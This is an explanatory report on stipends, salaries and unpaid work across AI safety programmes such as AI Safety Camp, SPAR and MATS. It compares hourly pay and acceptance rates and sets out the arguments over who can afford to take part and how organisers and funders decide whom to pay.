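# Unpaid work and low stipends in AI safety programmes: who can afford to take part

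## What AI safety programmes pay and what they leave unpaid

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people enter the field through short courses, bootcamps, mentored research projects and fellowships run by nonprofits, student groups and AI companies. Some of these programmes pay a stipend, a fixed sum for living costs or time, usually without an employment contract. Others offer unpaid places, in which participants work without a stipend or wage. A programme with "costs covered" pays for travel, housing or meals but does not replace the income a participant gives up to attend.

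Pay in AI safety programmes ranges from nothing to a full salary. Participants in AI Safety Camp, a remote research programme, spend about ten hours a week on a team project for fourteen weeks. Before its January to April 2026 edition, AI Safety Camp announced that it had no money for stipends and that any late grant would go only to people living in low-income countries. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a salary of $155,000 to $285,000 a year plus benefits for researchers on the residency at MATS, a research nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. MATS reserves the residency for experienced researchers with a substantial body of work, so the two programmes are unlikely to attract the same applicants. Full-time fellowships fall between the two. Newcomers do apply for these, and people on unpaid projects often hope to win one next.

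### Kinds of participation

Courses require the least of participants. BlueDot, a training organisation, runs a five-day course on strategy for artificial general intelligence and a six-day technical one, both free. Mikhail (2026), in *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide posted on the forum LessWrong in May, classes them as entry-level and thinks getting in should be easy. University reading groups serve a similar purpose. Participants in both come to study, so few would expect a wage, but running a group is work, and some organisers get money for it. Kairos, a nonprofit, offers them funding and mentorship through a fellowship called Pathfinder, which had 65 fellows at 51 universities in autumn 2025.

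In part-time remote research programmes, participants start producing things for other people to use. At AI Safety Camp, prospective project leads submit proposals, which the organisers help to improve, and then choose their teams from those who apply. Teams meet weekly and arrange their own hours in between. AI Safety Camp requires at least ten hours a week from project leads and expects the same of everyone else on the 27 projects of the 2026 edition. Leads on research projects need some research experience, such as a year of a PhD or an earlier programme. The budget for the next edition covers the organisers' salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing, but has no line for participants' time.

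Kairos runs SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, in which professionals from organisations such as Google DeepMind and RAND propose three-month projects and mentees apply to join them. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, most of them needing 5 to 20 hours a week. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Mentor* listing, from 2025, described SPAR as a volunteer programme in which mentors give 2 to 10 hours a week. This still seems true for mentees, since the only money SPAR advertises to them is prizes for the best posters and talks at its closing Demo Day, which totalled $7,000 last year. Split evenly among the 309 mentees Kairos counted in the autumn 2025 round alone, that would be about $23 each.

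MARS, a programme run by the student-founded Cambridge AI Safety Hub, starts with a week in person, followed by eight to ten weeks of part-time remote research. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board lists travel, accommodation, meals and a computing budget among the programme's benefits, but no stipend.

Bootcamps follow the same pattern, except that they take up a participant's whole day. ML4Good teaches groups of about 20 people for eight days, with free tuition, housing and meals. Participants pay for their own travel, though some help with fares is available. ARENA, a London bootcamp for engineers, lasts four to five weeks and, as Larkin notes, also covers travel and visas. A holiday allowance might cover eight days but usually not five weeks, and a person who takes five weeks of unpaid leave for ARENA loses more than a month's wages.

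Full-time fellowships are the first stage at which a stipend replaces an income. Fellows work on a research project with a mentor, mostly in person, for about ten weeks to five months. Besides MATS, these fellowships include Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* in Berkeley, ERA in Cambridge, and LASR Labs in London. *LASR Labs Winter 2027 AI Safety Research Programme* (Kamuri, 2026) advertised a £15,000 stipend in August. SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship* took its first group in September 2026. AI companies also run their own fellowships. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, fewer than SPAR took on as mentees in one autumn.

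A lot of unpaid work happens outside any programme. AISafety.com, an online directory of the field's resources, pays one full-time and one part-time salary, and everyone else is a volunteer. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board lists volunteer research and fact-checking roles, either for a few hours or long term, at The Midas Project, which campaigns for accountability at AI companies. It also lists volunteer posts at the campaign group PauseAI, which offers a stipend to some volunteers who average about eight hours a week, according to PauseAI's *Volunteer stipends*. These roles have no cohort and often no end date, so their hours are much harder to count than those of a fourteen-week project.

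Algoverse, a company that mentors students through AI research papers, charges tuition for its main programme. A commenter on Mikhail's guide put the price at roughly $3,000. Algoverse's founder replied that its separate AI safety fellowship is free to participants and funded by philanthropy. Mikhail added that every other programme in the guide is also free.

### Terms in late 2026

The table gives each programme's most recent terms. MATS and the Anthropic Fellows programme specify a 40-hour week, and the hourly figures for the other full-time places assume the same hours. Anyone who works longer earns less per hour than the table shows.

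| Programme | Hours and length | Stipend or salary | Costs covered | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | 10 hours a week, 14 weeks | None, except possibly in low-income countries | Some tools and computing | $0 |
| SPAR | 5–20 hours a week, 3 months | None; a few prizes | Computing | $0 |
| MARS | 1 week in person, then 8–10 weeks part-time | None listed | Travel, housing, meals, computing | $0 |
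| ML4Good | Full-time, 8 days | None | Tuition, housing, meals | $0 |
| ARENA | Full-time, 4–5 weeks | None listed | Travel, visa, housing, meals | $0 |
| SASH fellowship | About 11 weeks | S$5,000 a month | Housing, travel | S$29 |
| ERA | Full-time, 10 weeks | £10,000 | Working-day meals, visa support, travel | £25 |
| LASR Labs | Full-time, 13 weeks | £15,000 | Food, office, travel support | £29 |
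| MATS | 40 hours a week, 12 weeks | $1,600 a week | Housing, travel, weekday lunch and dinner | $40 |
| Constellation's Astra | Full-time, 5 months | $8,400 a month | Office, shared meals, computing | $48 |
| Anthropic Fellows | 40 hours a week, 4 months | $3,850 a week | Benefits, office, computing | $96 |
| MATS Residency | Full-time, 6–24 months | $155,000–$285,000 a year | Benefits, up to $25,000 for relocation | $75–$137 |
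| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | $350,000–$500,000 a year equivalent | Computing | $168–$240 |

The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* listing also gives the Anthropic Fellows rate, with British and Canadian equivalents of £2,310 and C$4,300 a week. The two residencies are for people well into a career, so their salaries are a poor guide to what a beginner can earn. Anthropic asks for professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and staff-level engineers, and its shortest placement, six weeks at the lowest rate, comes to about $40,000.

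### What the stipends come to per hour

AI Safety Camp has paid participants in the past. When raising money for its tenth edition, it set stipends at $1,000 for a team member and $1,500 for a research lead (now called a project lead), payable only to those who indicated that the money would help their work. Over fourteen weeks at ten hours a week, or 140 hours, that is $7.14 an hour for a team member and at most $10.71 for a lead, because ten hours is the minimum for leads.

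MATS's new winter rate is $1,600 a week, which is $40 an hour for a 40-hour week and $19,200 over the twelve weeks. For its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS advertised $5,000 a month, which is $1,250 a week, or $31.25 an hour, counting four weeks to the month. The winter rate is 28 per cent higher, but the older figure still circulates, and Larkin was giving it in November. Fellows who stay on for the extension of six to twelve months get $7,680 a month from MATS, or $48 an hour on the same count. These figures are before tax, and MATS warns that fellows may owe tax in their home countries.

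Astra pays $8,400 a month, or about $1,938 a week, which is $338 a week more than MATS. But MATS houses its fellows, and Astra's list of benefits does not include housing. The stipends differ by about $1,470 a month, so a fellow who would have to pay more than that for a room in Berkeley would be better off financially at MATS.

Accounting for housing would not close the gap between the unpaid and the paid programmes. An Anthropic fellow receives $3,850 a week, or $96.25 an hour for a 40-hour week. That is more than thirteen times the hourly rate AI Safety Camp used to pay a team member, and the fellow would earn the team member's entire stipend in about ten hours.

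People can keep their jobs while taking unpaid places, an advantage that hourly rates don't capture. Mikhail counts this as the main attraction of part-time programmes. A software engineer who joins a SPAR project in the evenings gives up free time but no salary, whereas they would have to leave work to take a place at MATS. Someone whose evenings already go to a second job or to children would have to find the ten hours elsewhere, with no stipend to pay for childcare.

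### How unpaid projects lead to paid places

Paid places are scarce. Mikhail guesses that the selective full-time fellowships accept 3 to 10 per cent of applicants, and gives about 5 per cent for MATS in summer 2026. Anthropic accepted 32 fellows from more than 2,000 applications for its autumn 2025 cohort, or at most 1.6 per cent, but that was a year ago and the programme has grown since. *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship*, a forum post, is named after the acceptance rate at Pivotal, another fellowship. A commenter on the post roughly guesses that acceptance rates have held steady for about two years because programmes grew along with demand. Pivotal, for example, went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

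Unpaid programmes are clearly not open to all. Larkin gives a figure of 20 per cent for part-time remote programmes in general, while Mikhail gives it for SPAR alone, as the chance that someone who applies to three to five projects gets into at least one. If those applications were independent, which they surely aren't, each would have only a 4 to 7 per cent chance. The guide also rates AI Safety Camp, MARS, Algoverse's free fellowship and the Apart Fellowship as harder to enter than SPAR. Apart begins with a three-day hackathon, advances 5 to 20 per cent of submissions to a second stage and takes 40 per cent of that stage's participants as fellows, so 2 to 8 per cent of submissions lead to an unpaid place. This rate is not strictly comparable with that of MATS, because a hackathon entry takes less effort than a full MATS application.

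Mikhail's sequence starts with BlueDot's courses, followed by ARENA or another way of building skills, then part-time unpaid research, and finally a full-time fellowship and a job. The unpaid stage is meant to produce a first strong research result, ideally a paper at a leading machine-learning conference. Mikhail believes, from anecdotal evidence, that the median person accepted to a full-time fellowship already has a first-author paper at that level or something equivalent. One unpaid project may not be enough to produce this, and the guide tells readers to expect several in a row. A round of AI Safety Camp followed by a round of SPAR at ten hours a week takes about 270 hours, or nearly seven full working weeks, which would earn $10,800 at MATS's current rate.

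No fellowship formally requires this sequence. MATS says that applicants need no earlier experience in AI safety, and Anthropic says that they need no PhD, background in machine learning or published papers. These statements can be true even if most successful applicants followed the sequence, because a programme that rejects nineteen out of twenty applicants can admit a few outsiders and fill its other places with people who have published papers. A former MATS employee commented under the guide that even on the staff they had not had such a clear view of how to order the programmes. That is some support for the sequence from an insider, but it doesn't measure how many successful applicants followed it.

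Some people can avoid the unpaid stage. Mikhail advises machine-learning researchers with several publications to apply straight to the top fellowships or to jobs. These researchers have usually published during a paid doctorate or job, so unpaid projects matter most to applicants who have had neither. For people who want to leave a job and retrain full-time, the guide points to career-transition grants from BlueDot and from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. It puts the median time for the move at a year or more, several times the period covered by any fellowship stipend a newcomer is likely to get.

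## The case for paying contributors and the case for unpaid places

Critics of unpaid work in AI safety tend to make three complaints without separating them, often in a single forum post. They say that it shuts out people who need an income (unfair exclusion), gives those who take part too little for what they contribute (unfair exchange), and deprives the field of people who would have been good at the work (waste of talent). A stipend can resolve one of these complaints without resolving the others.

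### Working for free to get paid work

Emily Marais (2026), in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, described six months of trying to enter the field as a freelance web designer. People in AI safety call anyone whose skill is not research or policy a "generalist", including designers, operations staff and communications people. Two careers services told Marais that the field needed her skills and encouraged her to put her volunteering first. She ran a user research process for AISafety.com and led a redesign of its events page. She also rebranded and rebuilt the website of another organisation, IAIGA.org, and set up a database for managing signatures. She lived on commercial projects, which she says she treated as the side project. By June she had promising leads but no paid contract in the field.

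Marais was concerned about a combination of three conditions, though she could accept each alone and did not accuse either organisation of exploiting her: worried people want to work on AI safety, they have to do free work to get work, and others expect them to make sacrifices for the cause. A designer who dislikes a client's terms can normally walk away, but someone who walks away from free AI safety work loses a reference that might lead to a paid job and can seem uncommitted, while plenty of other worried people are ready to step in. Marais had heard only "whispers of exploitation", so her post explains how abuse could happen but is not evidence of how often it does.

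Defenders of unpaid work reply that nobody profits from it. *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, a LessWrong post from November 2025, urged people whom fellowships keep rejecting to offer their time to existing projects. In the discussion, a commenter who had worked full-time for five years without a salary argued that volunteers in this field produce a common good that they also want, which is different from making money for an employer. This distinction is fair and rules out the comparison with unpaid internships at profitable companies, but it doesn't explain why a nonprofit where everyone wants the same good pays some of them and not the designer.

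Organisations also get less from unpaid work than the idea of free labour suggests. Jeff Kaufman's *EA Volunteering* (2016) explains that several organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, turned volunteers away because managing them typically took more staff time than they saved. Volunteers' spare hours vary, so staff cannot give them urgent work, and people expect an organisation to accept anyone who volunteers, though no employer would hire everyone who applied. Of 34 people who expressed interest in volunteering for GiveWell, a charity evaluator, seven ended up doing useful work. At that rate, if staff spent an hour briefing each newcomer, they would spend almost five hours for each useful volunteer.

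Kaufman had never worked for an organisation that took volunteers, and his one figure is at least a decade old. He also thought volunteering could go well when someone sees a gap and fills it without much coordination, as he did by making the Effective Altruism Forum usable on phones. Marais, who ran her own research and rebuilt a whole site, looks more like that case than like the 27 people who drifted away from GiveWell. Kaufman's argument gives good reason to doubt that organisations gain from the average volunteer, but it does little to justify leaving a professional unpaid for months of work.

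Applicants for paid jobs have made a similar complaint about work tests, the sample tasks employers set during hiring. Vaipan, a history PhD student, wrote in *EA-jobs interviews are used by organizations/companies as free labor* about spending hours on tasks for effective altruism organisations, more than half of them unpaid. One employer asked for a list of speakers for a panel, and another asked for a plan to manage a new research unit. Vaipan suspected the employers were using the results, but admitted when asked that this was only an impression.

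Several employers replied that they pay for tests. A commenter from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, said that it pays candidates whether or not they advance and only sets questions it has already researched. The Centre for Effective Altruism offers payment for longer tasks unless visa rules forbid it. A job-seeker who had made dozens of applications reported that employers had paid for the vast majority of tests. Most tests in that part of the job market are probably paid now, though employers who don't pay had little reason to join the thread.

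Paying candidates for tests is fairer to those who take them, but it can also mean that fewer applicants get the chance. One commenter involved in hiring acknowledged that without the expense, the organisation could set a lower bar for sending tests out. Another pointed out that a higher bar excludes people with middling CVs who might have done very well on the test.

### Who can afford to start

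The access argument for pay is that without it, people's finances affect who can take part before anyone has seen their work. Karen Maria Alston, another generalist trying to enter the field, asked in a comment on Marais's post whether the system was selecting people who can afford long periods of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. She thought volunteering, public writing and constant self-education were reasonable signs of commitment, but were hardest on experienced professionals with financial obligations. One of her mentors was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need to earn.

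Marais wondered in reply whether this selection was partly appropriate, given that the field depends on a small pool of donors. Jobs funded by short grants do suit people who can cope with insecurity, but having savings is different from coping well. Someone with a rich family can go a year without income whatever their temperament, while a steady person with two children can't.

People who recommend free work accept much of the access argument. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* limits its advice to readers with a sufficient financial safety net, which one commenter thought meant having at least six months' more money than you expect to need. Another commenter had seen people feel pressure to prove their commitment by quitting jobs or studies, when quitting would have put their families in financial trouble. When someone suggested that fellowship rejection letters should link to the post, another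 person objected that an applicant could read this as "you should totally do it for free instead", and wondered whether the word for that was "exploitative".

Linda Linsefors, an organiser of AI Safety Camp, argues that the camp widens access. In the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024), a funding appeal she wrote with Remmelt, she noted that some people cannot take the time to join MATS or similar programmes but can join a part-time online one. The camp also deliberately sets a lower bar, so it accepts people whom more selective programmes miss, some of whom later get into MATS.

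Thomas Kwa argued that the camp could no longer expect to attract the best people now that MATS had more prestige. Linsefors agreed that her participants were weaker on average, but replied that anyone who thought this made the camp worthless would have to believe both that only top talent matters and that MATS never rejects anyone worth accepting. She wasn't sure about the first belief and thought the second was "kind of insane".

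This seems right as far as it goes, and participants may well like the format. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* reports that interviewees tended to think they would prefer the remote version, although they hadn't tried both. But parents and full-time employees can take part because the work is remote and part-time, and paying them would not change that. Linsefors's argument strongly supports running programmes like AI Safety Camp, but it gives little reason to leave participants unpaid unless stipends would use up money the programme needs to exist.

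A part-time place also lets people test whether the work suits them while keeping a degree or day job, and AI Safety Camp has advertised its flexible hours in these terms. Linsefors says that the camp tells people what to expect, requires project leads to do the same, and lets participants decide, because "our participants are adults". She mentions one participant from the previous edition who regretted joining and could have learned more elsewhere. She also says that many alumni have told her it was useful, though alumni who stay in touch with an organiser are likely to be the satisfied ones.

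Chris Leong took part in AI Safety Camp and later led a project there. In a comment on the camp's appeal for its eleventh edition, Leong argued that people new to the field can't easily judge which projects are worth pursuing, and that the organisers should filter projects more. Linsefors answered that every project already needs a theory of impact that makes sense. Still, Leong's objection weakens the argument from informed consent, because a newcomer can know how many hours a project takes and that it pays nothing without knowing whether its research plan is any good.

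### Talent the field turns away

Money explains some of the lost talent, as with Alston's mentor, but *The Cost of a Closed Loop*, a pseudonymous 2026 post, describes a loss that had little to do with it. The author designs AI products for a living and wanted to apply those skills to animal welfare. An AI safety organisation rejected the author from its programmes three times in nine months, while its fundraising material featured a product the author had built independently. One of its leaders then asked whether the author would join a project as a volunteer graphic designer, a different job from designing products.

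The author already had a good salary, gave a tenth of it to animal welfare organisations, and wanted a place on a team rather than a pay cheque. A stipend would have made no difference, and a fee for the graphic design would have paid a product designer to choose colours for something other people had already planned.

The post blames selection through personal contacts, which the author thinks keeps perspectives narrow. The organisation listed two women among 12 fellows, and a second organisation, which turned the author down for a product design job, listed two among 31 technical staff. Both shares are below the 29 per cent of the movement that the author says are women. They don't establish bias in selection without the number of women who applied, and the organisations, which the author doesn't name, have not given their side. The author also reports winning an award and a place on a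 design programme outside the movement, which is some evidence that the rejections had more to do with the selectors than with the author's work.

Others doubt that the field is losing much. DW11, a pseudonymous commenter who works in communications, argued under Marais's post that if demand for generalists were really huge, nobody would need months of unpaid work to get a job. DW11 thought the field was more like publishing, where many people compete for few posts. If that is so, an organisation that loses one good designer can hire another, and it is mostly the applicants' time that is wasted. But Ben West's experience of trying to hire generalists suggests that a field can have too many applicants and still overlook the ones it needs. He wanted highly skilled people and struggled to write an advertisement that would attract them without just testing candidates' self-confidence. Referrals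 from people he trusted worked, but meant that he never hired from outside his circle.

### Commitment and motive

In its eleventh-edition appeal, AI Safety Camp called stipends a "commitment device" that lets young researchers concentrate on their projects without taking side jobs. Leong's experience supports this a little. The stipend eased Leong's worry about money and made it easier to focus, but Leong also credited the weekly meetings, which cost nothing, with getting work done that would otherwise have been put off until the next day. The stipends are also small. A team member's $1,000 over fourteen weeks is about $71 a week, or the pay from nearly five hours of a side job at $15 an hour. That covers about half the time the camp asks for, so it could matter to a student with a bar job but would make little difference to someone supporting a family.

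The opposite worry is that money draws in people who care less about the aim. DW11 comes closest to stating this, writing that a long history in AI safety circles predicts that someone will be committed and "won't just jump to a better paying job". DW11 had also seen people worry that MATS gives clever people the skills to go and work for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In a discussion of *Request*, a post asking people to stop advancing AI capabilities, a commenter suggested paying alignment workers slightly less than each could earn elsewhere. Slightly lower pay would deter people who only want the money and still let the rest pay their rent. Paying nothing is a much larger reduction, and it selects for people who have savings as well as for people who are committed.

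The suggestion fits the usual explanation of why machine-learning researchers earn more than generalists. An employer has to compete with the best job a candidate could take instead, which economists call the outside option. Suppose an engineer could earn $200,000 at a technology company and would accept a quarter less to work on safety. A nonprofit would have to offer $150,000. A designer who could earn $60,000 commercially and would accept the same percentage cut would come for $45,000. The engineer would be paid more than three times as much as the designer, even if the nonprofit valued their work equally.

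Differences in outside options are a sound explanation for a gap in salaries, but they can't justify paying one side nothing. Marais had commercial clients, so her time also had a market price, and she worked unpaid in the hope of paid work later. Outside options are also a bad guide to need, because the people with the worst alternatives get the lowest offers.

The argument that low pay selects for motivated people fits poorly with how the field pays. DW11 could see why technical fellowships would check that applicants care about safety, since their skills are in demand at companies building more powerful AI. A web designer or HR manager poses little risk of advancing that work. If low pay is a useful filter, it should be most useful for machine-learning researchers, whom the field pays best, and least useful for the generalists who work for months without pay.

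### Stipends or more places

With a fixed budget, money spent on stipends can't go towards running more projects or another edition. Linsefors, who would like to pay participants, accepts this. She calculated that stipends would take 76 per cent of AI Safety Camp's budget if donors funded it in full, and agreed with a critic that they provided not much more than 20 per cent of the camp's value. If costs rose in proportion to size, the same money could run about four camps without stipends. If both percentages are right, a dollar spent on organising does more than twelve times as much good as a dollar spent on stipends. But that difference depends heavily on the 20 per cent figure, which is a guess.

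Tristan Williams, who led a project at the camp, also saw "reasonable doubt that stipends make sense", though he insisted that the organisers should get paid. Supporters of stipends can answer that this arithmetic leaves out who is able to take the places. Four unpaid camps might offer hundreds of places, but someone who has to work every evening could not take any of them. Linsefors partly agrees, since she thinks stipends for participants in low-income countries are probably cost-effective. She would rather extend the camp's runway, the time it can go on without new income, than pay other participants.

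Unpaid work can also get an idea started before any funder would back it. Ariel Gil, whose organisation AI Standards Lab began as a project at the camp, wrote in support of its appeal that volunteer effort suits neglected opportunities like these. Some projects fail, and those with early results find it easier to get money. Gil guessed that without the camp, full-time work in the field would have come at least a year later and the European Union's AI standards would be a lot weaker. A founder's estimate in a fundraising document should be discounted somewhat, but the general point is plausible. Linsefors thinks the solution to alignment may be something nobody has thought of yet, and a committee that funds only what it already finds convincing would probably reject such an idea.

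Volunteering can also lead to a larger role. In a note to *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, the programmer known as plex described handing over Alignment Ecosystem Development, the organisation behind AISafety.com, to Bryce Robertson, a volunteer who had been helping competently. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post cited an aisafety.info volunteer who now works at Redwood, an AI safety research organisation. Neither mentioned how many other volunteers had put in similar hours without gaining such a role.

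In all these cases the contributors take the risk that a funder declined. The funder gets a tested idea for free if the project succeeds, and only the volunteers lose anything if it fails. One remedy would be to pay people afterwards for work that turned out well. A commenter who drafted a more encouraging rejection letter for fellowships wrote in it of hoping for such retroactive funding, but added that it was "not on the horizon".

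### Short paid contracts

*Plugging the generalist gap in AI safety with freelancers* (Marais, 2026) proposed that organisations try out newcomers on small paid jobs. Marais had published her first post nine days earlier and received her first offer of paid work in the field just afterwards. She thought she would probably not have had an offer yet if she had been looking for a full-time role. An organisation that pays for a couple of days' work loses little if the result is mediocre. If it goes well, the work gets done and the freelancer has a fee and something to show the next client. Marais suggested a directory of vetted freelancers, or a pilot in which a few organisations each commit to one well-defined project.

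Josh Davidoff, who works at a foundation outside effective altruism, liked the idea but thought it would suit only some jobs, such as web design, research memos and database checks, which have a clear end and a clear standard of quality. Much of a permanent generalist's value comes from noticing problems that no contract covers, such as unwritten rules or tensions between colleagues, and staying long enough to fix them. Defining a job well also takes staff time. Careful vetting takes too much effort to be worthwhile for a few days' work, but if the work is poor, someone has to notice, find another freelancer and have it done again. Paid freelancers therefore create much the same burdens for an organisation as those Kaufman counted for volunteers.

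Freelancers who replied to Marais raised further problems. Cathy Bogaart, a communications consultant, found few openings for her skills and had dealt with clients who didn't pay. Bec Cutter, a part-time finance chief in Australia, had found steady work with organisations of this kind, but she got it through people she had met in person at an effective altruism conference.

Cutter's experience suggests that short contracts would do more for fair exchange than for access. Marais would have been paid for her two websites, but a designer who knew nobody in the field might still never have heard of either job. Stipends based on need would do the reverse, since they could bring in someone who must earn a living but leave a comfortable professional giving away months of work. *The Cost of a Closed Loop* was written by someone who had a salary and was already meeting the right people, and who would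 gain little from either measure. A selector who assessed that person's product without knowing who had made it might have helped, even if the place on offer was unpaid.

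## How organisers and funders have decided whom to pay

AI Safety Camp tightened its stipend rules with every edition from 2024 onwards, mainly because it was short of money. The shortage began in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. FTX money had paid for some of the camp's grants, and creditors could try to recover it through a legal claim known as a clawback. The camp froze $255,000, roughly a year's pay for three staff, in case they did. The operations coordinator had to leave, and Linsefors and her co-organiser Remmelt Ellen ran the ninth edition, in early 2024, as volunteers.

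The organisers still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which funds many AI safety projects, but they could spend it only on participants' stipends. That left no money to pay the people running the camp. If Linsefors's later guess about the value of stipends was right, the $99,000 would have done more good as salaries. The organisers eventually found enough money for back pay.

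### From most participants to none

AI Safety Camp's organisers wrote on the funding page for the tenth edition, in 2025, that they had restricted stipends to low-income countries. In their call for research leads, they had invited leads to apply for stipends and warned that they might have to limit team members' stipends to people from lower-income countries, so the restriction applied to team members, and leads could get a stipend wherever they lived. The final accounts show $76,000 in stipends for research leads and low-income participants together, 40 per cent of the edition's $189,000 budget. Most of the rest paid three organisers.

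AI Safety Camp asked donors for up to $300,000 for its eleventh edition and raised about $45,000. By September 2025, when its call for project leads closed, it had no stipend money and was reserving any late grant for people in low-income countries. Project leads in rich countries therefore no longer had priority for stipends.

SFF then offered to match donations up to $110,000. AI Safety Camp set the matched money aside for low-income stipends, team expenses and a $10,000 salary raise, while donors could direct their own gifts elsewhere. Someone who gave $5,000 towards campaigns to pause AI would also bring in $5,000 for stipends, expenses and the raise. At one point in the appeal, donors had given $20,000. Matching that would leave $10,000 for stipends and expenses after the full raise, enough for at most ten stipends at the old team rate.

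In January 2026, AI Safety Camp began raising money for its twelfth edition, with a budget that included no stipends at any level of funding. The first $126,000 would go to salaries and project support, and any further money, up to a total of $180,000, would extend the camp's runway. Larkin gives the dates for team applications as 13 to 29 November 2026. A late grant could have added stipends for those applicants, but the January budget offered none.

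### How many places a stipend costs

In its appeal for the eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp told donors what it could do with four different sums.

| Money raised | Projects | What the money adds | Money raised per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 10 | A basic income for two organisers, but no full edition | $1,500 |
| $40,000 | 25 | Salaries for two organisers and a full edition | $1,600 |
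| $70,000 | 35 | A third organiser | $2,000 |
| $300,000 | 40 | Stipends | $7,500 |

The last $230,000 pays for stipends and adds only five projects. An edition without stipends costs $70,000, so the same money would fund about three more of them, with 115 projects in total.

That comparison slightly overstates the relative cost of stipends. The organisers planned to top up donations with about $21,000 left over from earlier camps, which they could spend only once. If the full cost of an edition with 35 projects is $91,000, then $230,000 pays for two and a half of them. The stipend budget also looks higher than necessary. Stipends of $1,500 for 40 leads and $1,000 for 150 team members, plus a 9 per cent administration fee, come to $228,900, so the organisers seem to have allowed for nearly everyone claiming. But they offer stipends only to people who say the money would help their work. For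 the tenth edition's 32 projects, they put the maximum stipend total at $142,000. Scaled up to 40 projects, that is about $178,000, or just under two editions at $91,000 each.

Two editions is still a lot to give up, because the camp runs once a year and the money would keep it open for another two years. Linsefors said she would rather buy that kind of security. The calculation assumes that the camp can keep finding good projects. It had 405 applications for the tenth edition, so it is unlikely to run out of applicants, but good project leads may be scarcer.

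*Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising*, a post on the Field Building Blog, names stipends as one of the things that put donors off, because stipends account for most of the gap between the smallest and largest sums the camp requests. The blogger had received a stipend of about $900 and still thought the camp should have spent the money on something else. This opinion deserves some weight, since a recipient has no obvious motive to argue against stipends, but someone who could not have taken part without the $900 would probably have disagreed.

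### Who comes first

When money is short, the order in which the camp pays people matters more than its rates. In the appeal for its eleventh edition, the camp put leads first, then team members in low-income countries, then all other team members.

Paying leads first protects the projects, because several other people may lose their work if a lead leaves for a paid job. The camp had set aside up to $36,000 for leads in the tenth edition, enough to pay 24 leads $1,500 each. There were 32 projects, which suggests that some leads did not ask for money. A lead with a comfortable income could still truthfully say that the money would help.

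Team members in low-income countries come next, with up to $28,000 in the tenth edition. A fixed sum goes further where living is cheap, and organisers can easily check country of residence without asking for bank statements. But residence is a rough guide to need, since it could favour a well-paid software engineer in Bangalore over a student in London who works evenings to pay the rent.

The student would be among the remaining team members. Paying them would have taken up to $78,000, more than the camp needed for the other two groups together, and it did not have the money. As a result, poor applicants in rich countries got nothing, just as wealthy ones did. The organisers could have asked these team members about hardship and paid only those in real difficulty. If that had been one in five of the 78 people the $78,000 would have covered, the cost would have been about $16,000. But someone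 would have had to judge the claims, and only two or three organisers were running the whole programme.

ML4Good, an eight-day bootcamp, helps participants with fares instead of paying stipends. Fares have known prices, so the organisers don't have to estimate what a participant's time is worth. However, this help doesn't cover the wages that some people would lose by attending.

### PauseAI's stipend for proven volunteers

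PauseAI pays some volunteers €2,100 a year, or €175 a month, for an average of eight hours a week. That is about €5 an hour, including money for expenses. A volunteer who spends €50 a month on train fares and flyers keeps €125 for nearly 35 hours, or about €3.60 an hour.

PauseAI says that its volunteer stipend is tax-free in the Netherlands and that the law bars it from reimbursing further costs. So Dutch rules on paying volunteers seem to have shaped the terms more than any estimate of what volunteers need. Recipients in other countries may have to pay tax. US citizens and residents can't apply, because a separate organisation, PauseAI US, manages American volunteers.

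In a draft of fuller rules, PauseAI planned to prefer applicants who had already contributed consistently and to prioritise work with high potential impact, even if some countries ended up with more stipends than others. The criteria did not include financial need. Each stipend would last six months, with a monthly meeting to discuss progress.

Choosing whom to pay based on their unpaid work is a sensible way to keep good volunteers when there is money for only a few, but it does little to bring in people who can't afford to volunteer, because they have no such work to show. AI Safety Camp's stipends, when it had them, could go to such people before they had done any work.

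### What funders gave as their reasons

The best-documented refusal was based on the quality of the camp's research leads and their teams, not on stipends. Oliver Habryka assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants for work on AI and other threats to humanity's future. He thinks this was the 2023 edition. The camp had started to rely more heavily on its research leads, so he mostly judged the leads and their teams, and almost none of them excited him. He also thought the leads were markedly worse than in earlier years, so he was unwilling to rely on the camp's past results. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were so few that he recommended against a grant.

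Funding only those teams would have made support depend on how promising a project was, as it does at selective fellowships. AI Safety Camp instead accepts every project above a minimum standard, as Linsefors explained in the discussion of the appeal for its eleventh edition. She was not surprised that someone could dislike most of the projects on the list, but she expected people to disagree about which ones were bad. She also noted that Habryka's change of mind coincided with a large fall in AI safety funding.

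Linsefors's reply explains why one assessor might dislike most of the projects in any year. It explains the decline less convincingly, because Habryka was comparing the camp with its own earlier editions and still thought well of the fund's past grants to it. She suggested that the new format may have made him look more closely at the projects, or may have produced projects he liked less. The second possibility is close to his own view. A funder who shares that view would also have little reason to pay for stipends that go to leads first.

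The camp reported more encouraging feedback from SFF. One comment came from "a big believer in this project". The other was a general explanation that about 100 projects had swamped the fund and that money had become tighter after Open Philanthropy stopped funding the rationalist community, the network around LessWrong. The camp received $30,000 from SFF's speculation grantors, individuals who can make smaller grants early, but nothing from the main round. Feedback to rejected applicants tends to be kind, so it may be incomplete.

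Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, may therefore have hurt the camp's chances of funding without refusing it, by leaving more projects to compete for SFF's money. It did give $200,000 to a policy project that began at the camp. Its career-transition grants can replace a salary, unlike a $1,000 stipend, but each person has to win one separately.

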